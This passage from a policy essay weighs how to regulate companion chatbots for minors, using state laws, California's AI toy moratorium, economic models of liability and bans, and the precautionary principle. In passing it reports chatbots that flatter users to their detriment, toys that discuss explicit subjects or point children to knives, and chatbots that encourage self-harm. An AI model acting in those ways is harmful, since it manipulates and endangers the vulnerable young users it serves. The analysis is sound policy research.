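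Drug approval is the model for her proposal, and it has produced more reliable evidence than any other rule in the table. A company that wants to sell a drug must first run controlled trials that it would otherwise have little reason to pay for. Bernstein reports that over a third of applications at first receive a letter listing deficiencies instead of approval, and that most companies that resubmit eventually succeed. By the end of 2024, the FDA had approved 11 of 21 new drugs that received such letters in 2023.

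Requiring approval moves the measurement problem to the company without solving it. Showing that a chatbot lowers well-being by no more than 0.05 standard deviations takes about as many people as detecting an effect of that size, roughly 6,400 in each group. The company would face the same problems with comparison, time and ethics as academic researchers, and might have to start again after a major update. There is also no agreed way to measure whether a chatbot "displaces" friends. A good product could therefore stay off the market because nobody can establish its effects in time, which is also why a bad one now stays on it.

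Something close to this has already happened to Woebot, a therapy chatbot that reduced symptoms of depression in a two-week trial with 70 students, published in 2017. Its maker closed the app in 2025, and the founder, Alison Darcy, largely blamed the cost and difficulty of meeting the FDA's requirements. General assistants, which didn't need approval, kept answering the same kinds of questions. A small company with a careful product for shy teenagers would face similar costs under Bernstein's scheme, while OpenAI or Google could probably afford the trials.

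Bernstein replies to part of this by arguing that companies already collect detailed data on their users for advertising and for training models, so the question is whether they must share it. That is a good answer for dangers that the data can show, such as excessive hours or encouragement of self-harm. It is weaker for harm to friendships, because the logs do not record whom the girl would have called if she had not opened the app.

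Her suggestion that companies test withdrawn products "on a limited basis" before they return is more promising. A regulator could let a few thousand teenagers, chosen at random from applicants whose parents agreed, use a new AI companion. It could then compare them with the applicants who had to wait, and widen access if nothing went wrong. Such a trial would not detect rare or slow injuries, but it would produce evidence that neither New York's list nor California's audits will. It would also let some children use a good product while the regulator was deciding.

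### A pause for toys

California has temporarily banned one small class of product. GovBuddy's *SB 867* (2026) reproduces the enacted text, which forbids anyone to make, sell or offer a toy that includes a companion chatbot, and defines a toy as a physical product for play by children under 16. The ban expires on January 1, 2031. The bill passed the Senate unanimously and the Assembly by 74 to 1, and Newsom signed it on the same day as Adam's Law.

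The evidence for the moratorium came mostly from tests of toys. Senator Steve Padilla's office reported in *First-In-Nation AI Toy Moratorium Moves to Governor’s Desk* that researchers found such toys would discuss sexually explicit subjects in depth and tell children where to find matches or knives. These findings did not require any child to have been hurt, and they are good grounds for keeping those particular toys out of a nursery. Supporters quoted in the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis also cited the death of Sewell Setzer, but this is much weaker evidence about toys because he was a teenager using an app. The California Legislature's *SB 867*, a Senate analysis, lists the children's group Children Now as the bill's sponsor, and the California Retailers Association and the Civil Justice Association of California among its opponents.

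An end date limits the damage if the legislature has made a mistake. Toys with chatbots become legal again in 2031 unless the legislature acts, so supporters of the ban will have to make their case again. They may have little new to say, because the act does not order a study, set a safety standard or require toymakers to submit test results, although Padilla's office describes the pause as time to modernize the state's toy safety laws. Congress also meant its suspension of the saccharin ban to be temporary, but renewed it for years.

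Researchers could still learn something from the pause by comparing young children in California with similar children elsewhere, before and after January 2027, because toys with chatbots remain legal in most of the country. They would need many families, since few children own such a toy, and would have to start collecting data almost immediately.

The act also relies on SB 243 for its penalties. Anyone injured by a banned toy can claim at least $1,000 per violation, which may worry a large retailer but not an overseas seller who ships directly to parents.

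### Twelve state laws

By September 2026, twelve states had passed laws on companion chatbots. The count in *What 12 State ‘Companion Bot’ Laws Demand of AI Providers* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026) includes New York's 2025 law and California's SB 243, but not Adam's Law or New York's October act, which came later. The laws in New York, California and Hawaii are in force, and the other nine take effect in 2027.

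| Type of rule | States |
|---|---|
| Disclosure that the user is talking to AI | All twelve |
| A protocol for detecting suicidal users and referring them to help | All twelve |
| Extra safeguards for minors, generally "reasonable measures" | California, Colorado, Georgia, Hawaii, Idaho, Iowa, Nebraska, Oregon, Washington |
| A ban on offering minors a chatbot foreseeably capable of listed harms | Connecticut |

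Several of the twelve also forbid chatbots from posing as mental health professionals, and Colorado extends this to dietitians and lawyers. A company usually must have the crisis protocol to offer a chatbot in the state, so a regulator can act against a company without one before any user is in danger. The disclosure rules work in much the same way. They are inexpensive to follow and easy to check, but they would do little for the girl with the chatbot in bed, who probably knows she is talking to a machine.

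Most protections for minors apply only when the company knows, or has reason to know, a user's age. Colorado requires companies to make commercially reasonable efforts to estimate age, and Georgia requires this where there is a risk of sexually explicit content. Five states, including Connecticut, cover any chatbot that simulates human conversation, while most others cover only systems that seem human and sustain a relationship. A company that offers one product nationwide will have to either build to the strictest law or run different versions in different states.

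Connecticut's rule closely resembles the "not foreseeably capable" test that Newsom vetoed in California because he thought it might lead companies to shut minors out. That prediction will be tested in Connecticut in 2027, when companies have to decide whether to redesign their chatbots for the state's teenagers or stop serving them.

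## Choosing a rule by the cost of its mistakes

Newsom's veto risked leaving harmful chatbots on sale, while Connecticut's law risks cutting teenagers off from useful ones. Several economists and lawyers have worked out ways to choose between rules by comparing how bad each one's likely mistakes would be.

### Which mistake lasts longer

Easterbrook (1984), in *The Limits of Antitrust*, compared two mistakes a court can make about a business practice. If it wrongly permits a practice that creates a monopoly, the high prices eventually attract rivals, which reduces the damage. If it wrongly condemns a useful practice, the precedent binds every other firm, and the benefit may be lost for good. He concluded that a court in doubt should lean toward permitting the practice.

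Easterbrook also explained why wrong condemnations persist. A company accused of a forbidden practice usually denies it, because defending the practice would mean admitting to it, so judges rarely hear the argument that might change their minds. He pointed out that the doctors' fee caps in *Maricopa*, which the Court treated as price fixing, could also have helped cheaper doctors identify themselves to patients. *Dr. Miles*, which stood for 96 years, is a good example of the error he feared.

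Baker (2015), in *Taking the Error Out of "Error Cost" Analysis*, replies that antitrust conservatives have applied a neutral method with mistaken assumptions, including that a bad precedent outlasts a monopolist's power and that courts can't tell harmful conduct from useful conduct. Thomas Lambert, another antitrust scholar, agrees with Easterbrook that the law should minimize the combined cost of errors and of deciding cases, but doubts that wrong condemnations are systematically worse than wrong acquittals.

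Easterbrook's argument for permission applies poorly to companion chatbots because it assumes that customers who dislike what a monopolist does will leave when a rival offers something better. In Ibrahim and colleagues' test, more people chose the flattering chatbot than either alternative, so competition may reward the product that leaves its users worse off. Easterbrook's point about mistaken bans applies better, since a company that can't sell a product has little reason to pay for research that might clear it.

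### How often the question comes up

Kaplow observed that rules cost more to write than standards but less to apply. Lawmakers write a rule only once, so fixing the law's content in advance is cheaper when it will govern the same conduct many times.

Suppose that defining "flattery" by regulation would cost New York $4 million more than leaving the word to the courts, but would save $400,000 in legal and expert fees per dispute. The regulation would pay for itself after ten disputes, or fewer if it also reduces what companies spend on legal advice. If chatbots change so much that the attorney general must rewrite the definition every two years at the same cost, the regulation would need ten disputes every two years to pay for itself.

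The same few companion chatbot behaviors recur in millions of conversations, which favors a fixed rule, but the technology is not stable, which favors a standard. A legislature that followed Kaplow's reasoning would probably write a fixed rule against chatbots claiming to be human, because that rule will mean the same thing in 2030, and use a standard for methods of holding a child's attention that developers haven't invented yet. This reasoning doesn't show that the rule is a good one, since a rule can be inexpensive to apply and still give the wrong result thousands of times.

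### Who knows, who can pay and who will sue

The choice between suing afterward and regulating beforehand depends on the four conditions that Shavell identified.

| Condition | Liability works better when | Regulation works better when | Companion chatbots |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge of the risk | The company knows more than the authority | The authority knows more | Mixed: companies have the transcripts, but only an authority could combine them with school and health records |
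| Ability to pay | The company could pay for all the harm | The harm could exceed its assets | Google and Meta could pay; many specialist services could not |
| Likelihood of a suit | Victims notice the harm and sue | The harm is scattered or hard to trace | Strongly favors regulation |
| Administrative cost | Harm is rare, so few cases arise | Compliance is easy to check | Mixed: trials over mental harm are expensive, but age checks burden every user |

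Shavell (2012) argues that liability has a built-in advantage in administrative cost because a court examines only the companies whose products hurt someone, while a regulator also has to check companies whose products never hurt anyone. That advantage shrinks when a single case needs eleven experts on causation.

Shavell (1983), in *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation*, also worked out what happens when victims seldom sue. In his model, a company chooses how much to spend on safety, and more spending makes an accident less likely. The best amount for society minimizes spending plus expected harm. A company that faces only liability instead minimizes its spending plus the damages it expects to pay, which are less than the expected harm if some victims don't sue or if the company's assets are too small to cover the harm.

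Suppose a company that spends *x* million dollars on safety has a 1/(1 + *x*) chance of causing serious harm. That harm would be $25 million for a homework app and $225 million for a companion chatbot. The best amount to spend is then $4 million for the homework app and $14 million for the companion. If the companies expect to pay for only 2 percent of the harm, the homework company spends nothing and the companion company spends about $1.1 million.

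A regulator who couldn't tell the two products apart would do best to require about $10.2 million of safety spending on each, which is too much for one and too little for the other. Safety and expected harm would then cost about $43 million in total, compared with $38 million at the ideal and $132 million under liability, which is too weak here to have much effect.

Shavell found that it is often best to combine a moderate standard for everyone with the threat of lawsuits, which pushes the riskiest companies to do more. He also showed that liability adds nothing if it is weak enough. With a $10.2 million standard in place, the companion company in this example would spend more only if it expected to pay for over 56 percent of the harm. At 2 percent, only the regulation would affect its spending.

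### A model of the choice

A legislature deciding whether to ban companion chatbots for minors, or to do nothing, can set out the comparison with five numbers:

- *q* is the chance that the class is harmful (in the causation formula, the same letter stood for a rate of illness)
- *H* is the average harm per user if the class is harmful
- *b* is the average benefit per user, in the same units as *H*
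- *s* is the share stopped
- *r* is the substitute harm ratio

Without a ban, each user gets *b* and faces an expected harm of *qH*. With a ban, the share *s* gives up both. The others, 1 − *s*, move to a substitute, where they keep the benefit but face *r* times the harm. The ban therefore reduces expected harm by *qH*(1 − (1 − *s*)*r*) per original user and loses *bs* of benefit. It beats doing nothing when

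*qH*(1 − (1 − *s*)*r*) > *bs*

Let *b* be 1 and *H* be 20. If a harmful chatbot seriously harms one user in 100 and leaves the rest unhurt, an *H* of 20 means that each serious case is as bad as 2,000 children losing the ordinary benefit. The table gives the chance of harm above which a ban is the better choice.

| Share stopped | *r* = 0.5 | *r* = 1 | *r* = 1.5 | *r* = 2 | *r* = 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
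| 20 percent | 1.7% | 5% | never | never | never |
| 60 percent | 3.8% | 5% | 7.5% | 15% | never |
| 90 percent | 4.7% | 5% | 5.3% | 5.6% | 6% |

If a ban stops 60 percent of use and the substitutes are no worse than the banned product, a 5 percent chance of harm is enough to justify the ban. If the substitutes are twice as harmful, the chance must be at least 15 percent. If they are 2.5 times as harmful, a ban makes things worse however likely the harm is.

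When *r* is 1, the threshold is *b*/*H* whatever share of use the ban stops. Each child who stops gives up one unit of benefit and avoids 20*q* of expected harm, and a child who ignores the ban is no better or worse off. Widespread evasion therefore reduces the good a ban does but doesn't make the ban a mistake, unless the substitutes are worse or the ban imposes burdens that don't shrink as evasion grows. Age checks on adults are one such burden. If they amount to 0.3 units for each child who used the chatbot, the threshold rises to 7.5 percent when the ban stops 60 percent of use, and to 20 percent when it stops only 10 percent.

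A feature ban can do better than either doing nothing or a full ban. Suppose a feature ban keeps every child on a plainer chatbot, with half the harm and 80 percent of the benefit. It beats doing nothing once *q* exceeds 2 percent. If a full ban stops 60 percent of use, substitutes are equally harmful, and the ban has no other drawbacks, it beats the feature ban only when *q* exceeds 20 percent. These results depend on children staying with the plainer chatbot instead of leaving for a warmer one, and nobody has yet observed whether they do under New York's law.

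### What damages would have to be

If 2 percent of injuries end in payment, a company that leaves the product on sale pays for 2 percent of the harm. Suppose a chatbot seriously injures one child in 1,000, and each injury does $3 million of harm, the amount the jury awarded K.G.M. in compensation. The expected harm is $3,000 per child, but the company expects to pay $60. If the dangerous feature brings in $100 per child, the company profits by keeping it.

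The textbook remedy is to multiply damages by one over the chance that the injurer will have to pay them. *Deterrence and Damages* calls this the "multiplier principle" and gives the example that a violation with a one-in-four chance of punishment should carry a penalty of four times the harm. If the chance is 2 percent, the multiplier is 50. Polinsky and Shavell (1998), in *Punitive Damages*, argue that courts should ordinarily award punitive damages if, and only if, the injurer had a significant chance of escaping liability.

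American law doesn't allow a multiplier of 50 in practice. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), the U.S. Supreme Court said that few punitive awards of more than nine times the compensation will satisfy the Constitution. At that limit, a company pays ten times the harm in each case it loses, so it bears 20 percent of the total harm, or $600 per child in the example. A punitive award equal to the compensation, as in K.G.M.'s case, would bring the figure down to $120. In *Philip Morris v. Williams* (2007), the Court added that a jury may not punish a company for injuring people outside the lawsuit, who are the people a multiplier is meant to account for.

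A small company couldn't pay such a large judgment anyway. Fifty times $3 million is $150 million, almost five times what Character.AI's platform sold for at auction, and a $150 million judgment deters a company with $32 million no more than a $32 million judgment would. Polinsky and Shavell also doubt that large awards punish the right people, since shareholders and customers often bear the cost rather than the responsible employees.

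In 1984, the law professor David Rosenberg proposed instead that a company pay in proportion to the probability that it caused each injury. In the earlier example of 2,000 seriously ill children, of whom a chatbot had harmed 100, each child would recover 5 percent of their loss. The company would pay the equivalent of 100 full awards, which matches the harm it did. But a court would need large studies to establish the 5 percent figure, and nobody has done them. Few families would sue for 5 percent of their loss.

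Penalties that a public authority collects are more practical because no family has to sue. California's penalty for a negligent violation is $5,000 per affected child, which would average $3,000, equal to the expected harm, if prosecutors caught three in five violations.

### Deciding now or waiting

The model so far assumes the choice is final, but a legislature can change the rule when it learns more. Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher examined this problem in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974), using the example of a natural area that could be built on before anyone knows how much people will come to value it. A developer who waits can still build later, but the area can't be recovered once it is built over. Even a decision-maker who doesn't mind risk should therefore demand more than the usual expected gain before building. Economists call the extra value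 of keeping the choice open quasi-option value.

With companion chatbots, either choice could be hard to undo. Suppose again that *b* = 1 and *H* = 20 and, for simplicity, that a ban stops all use. The legislature decides now and can decide again in five years. If it will learn nothing in the meantime, the threshold is still 5 percent.

Suppose first that permission is hard to reverse, perhaps because the industry has grown powerful, and that evidence will arrive from other countries even if the chatbots are banned here. Permitting them now yields an expected 1 − 20*q* in each of the two periods. Banning them yields nothing in the first period and an expected 1 − *q* in the second, because the legislature lifts the ban if they prove harmless. The ban is better when *q* exceeds about 2.6 percent, roughly half the ordinary threshold.

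Now suppose that the legislature can easily withdraw permission, but only use produces evidence. Permitting the chatbots yields 1 − 20*q* in the first period. The legislature then keeps them only if they are harmless, so the second period yields 1 − *q*. A ban yields nothing in either period, because nobody learns whether it was needed. Permission is better when *q* is below about 9.5 percent, nearly twice the ordinary threshold.

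The more places adopt a ban, the less evidence researchers can gather about the harm. A ban in New York leaves most of the country for comparison. Researchers used similar differences to study Facebook, which reached colleges at different times. A national ban like the GUARD Act would remove most of that comparison.

A legislature can also ban the product except in a small trial. In this example, with *q* at 9 percent, a permanent ban is worth 0 per child, and letting everyone use chatbots until the evidence arrives is worth about 0.1. A trial with 1 percent of children, followed by general release if the product proves harmless, is worth about 0.9. Such a trial would enroll about 200,000 of America's 20 million teenagers, more than enough to detect an average shift of 0.05 standard deviations. It would still be too small to detect, within a year, a doubling of an illness that strikes one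 person in 10,000.

The same numbers illustrate Easterbrook's point about duration. Each year, a wrong ban loses a benefit of 1, and a wrong permission does a net harm of 19 (20 minus the benefit). If a wrong ban lasts ten times as long as a wrong permission, the threshold rises from 5 percent to about 34 percent. If a wrong permission lasts ten times as long, as it might when the harm is as hard to see as that of leaded petrol, the threshold falls to about 0.5 percent. Earlier cases don't show which mistake generally lasts longer. Congress stopped the saccharin ban, but the cyclamate ban is still in force.

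### The precautionary principle

Many supporters of early bans rely on the precautionary principle, the idea that authorities may act against a serious danger before science has confirmed it. Gasiola, Cen and Zufall trace its role in EU law to rules on the environment, health and safety. The European Commission set out an official version in its *Communication on the Precautionary Principle* (2000), partly to assure trading partners that it would not use the principle to disguise protectionism.

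The Commission's version of the precautionary principle is more demanding than "better safe than sorry". It starts with as complete a scientific assessment as possible and treats the decision to act as political. Any measure should be proportionate, non-discriminatory and consistent with earlier measures in similar areas. The authority should examine the costs and benefits of acting and of not acting, review the measure as new data arrive, and be able to assign responsibility for producing the missing evidence.

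California's ban on chatbot toys meets part of this test because its end date gives lawmakers an occasion to review it, but it doesn't make anyone responsible for finding out whether the toys do harm. Barring minors from companion chatbots but not from equally warm general assistants would seem inconsistent.

In *Laws of Fear* (2005), the legal scholar Cass Sunstein argued that if any possible danger is a reason to forbid something, the precautionary principle also forbids bans, since they carry dangers of their own. A rule that keeps a drug off the market until it is proven safe protects some patients but lets others die while they wait. Sunstein thinks the principle seems to provide guidance only because people notice some risks and overlook others. The people whom a ban deprives of help are easy to overlook because nobody can identify them.

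Defenders reply by limiting the principle to the worst dangers. The United Nations' 1992 Rio Declaration applies it to "threats of serious or irreversible damage". The philosopher Stephen Gardiner limits it further in *A Core Precautionary Principle* (2006). He would choose the option with the least bad worst outcome only when nobody has reliable probabilities, when the alternatives could end in something unacceptable, and when people care little about gains beyond what the cautious option guarantees. Sunstein himself accepts a special rule for catastrophes. Daniel Steel's *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle* (2015) answers the objection more directly by requiring that the version of the principle used to justify a precaution not also condemn that precaution.

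Steel's test works well on individual features. A chatbot that encourages a child's suicide could cause severe and irreversible harm, and banning such encouragement risks no comparable harm. The test gives a less clear result for a ban on all companions, because 30 of the Replika users in the survey of students said the app had stopped their suicidal thoughts. If even a few of them were right, the ban could cause the same kind of harm it aims to prevent.

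Limiting the principle in this way also excludes much of the diffuse harm that prompted the debate. A winter of poor sleep is neither severe nor irreversible for the girl who has it. Lead exposure lowered Americans' IQ by an average of 2.6 points. That loss was permanent, but hardly anyone would have called it severe in one person. Whether such a harm qualifies depends on whether the authority judges severity person by person or across the population.

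EU lawmakers seem to have followed reasoning similar to that in the model, although without numbers. Gasiola, Cen and Zufall (2026), in *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act*, interpret the act's prohibitions as the result of legislators weighing the possible harm to people's rights against the purpose of the system, and then the reduction in risk against the burden on companies and regulators. The medical exception to the ban on inferring emotions at work fits this reading, because the harm is the same and only the purpose is better. They think the act requires an authority to consider the severity of the harm first.

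### Evidence before policy or policy before evidence

In *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025), the computer scientists Stephen Casper, David Krueger and Dylan Hadfield-Menell criticize calls to hold AI regulation in general to a high standard of evidence. They argue that the existing evidence is lopsided, because companies control much of what researchers can study and new dangers have no track record. They also note that tobacco and fossil fuel companies demanded more research to delay regulation. They think rules that make companies document, test and disclose need less proof of harm than rules that limit what companies may sell. They list fifteen goals for policies that would produce evidence.

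*Advancing Science- and Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025), by Rishi Bommasani and colleagues, gives evidence a more central place. They want scientific understanding to guide policy, and note that different fields accept different kinds of proof. They also want governments to speed up the production of evidence through incentives for testing before release, more disclosure, monitoring of harm after release, and protection for outside researchers.

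The two papers recommend many of the same measures, and a rule like California's audit requirement fits both. They differ more in emphasis, over how much a legislature should infer from a lack of proof, which depends on how thoroughly the harm has been studied. Suppose a legislature sees a 10 percent chance that companion chatbots lower well-being by 0.1 standard deviations and a 90 percent chance that they have no effect. A trial of 183 people, the size of the one that compared a companion with word games, would have only about a 10 percent chance of detecting such an effect. If it found nothing, the legislature should lower its estimate only to 9.5 percent, which is still above the 5 percent threshold in the simple example. If a trial with about 1,600 people in each group found nothing, the estimate should fall to 2.3 percent.

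This supports Casper and his colleagues against anyone who finds a few small null results reassuring. It also supports Bommasani and his colleagues, because a well-designed trial could move the legislature across the threshold.

### Which conclusions survive the guesswork

The main criticism of this arithmetic is that *q* and *H* are guesses. Legislators and lobbyists can choose numbers that support the position they already hold, whether for or against a ban. Gasiola and colleagues warn of "risk hacking", in which companies that assess their own risks choose methods that put their products in a lightly regulated class.

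Levy and Perl (2026), in *Bounding the Black Box*, point out that no major framework for governing AI specifies in numbers how much risk is acceptable. In aviation, by contrast, a safety-critical function such as flight control may fail no more than once in a billion hours. They propose that an authority first set an acceptable failure rate, which is a judgment about values, and that testers then measure whether a system meets it. This would work better for conduct that testers can count, such as encouraging self-harm, than for loneliness, but separating the value judgment from the measurement is useful for both. In the model, *b*/*H* is mostly a judgment about values, while *q*, *s* and *r* are questions of fact.

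To see how much the guesses matter, let *H* range from 5 to 100 times the benefit of a companion chatbot. Some conclusions hold throughout that range:

- **Bad substitutes defeat a ban.** The point at which worse substitutes cancel a ban's gains doesn't depend on *q* or *H*. Regulators can estimate *s* and *r* within months, while a good estimate of *q* may take years.
- **Features of no use to a child are easy cases.** Encouraging self-harm and pretending to be human do a child almost no good. If the benefit is 0.01 and substitutes are equally harmful, the threshold is at most 0.2 percent.
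- **General assistants are hard to ban outright.** If a general assistant is worth ten times as much to a child as a companion, a full ban needs at least a 10 percent chance of harm at the top of the range. At the bottom of the range, even certain harm would not justify one.

The case for banning all companion chatbots does depend on the guesses. If the substitutes are equally harmful, the threshold for a ban runs from a 1 percent chance of harm at the highest guess of how bad the harm would be to 20 percent at the lowest. A legislator who puts the chance above 20 percent would vote for a ban whichever guess is right, and one who puts it below 1 percent would vote against. Anyone in between has to decide how bad the harm would be.
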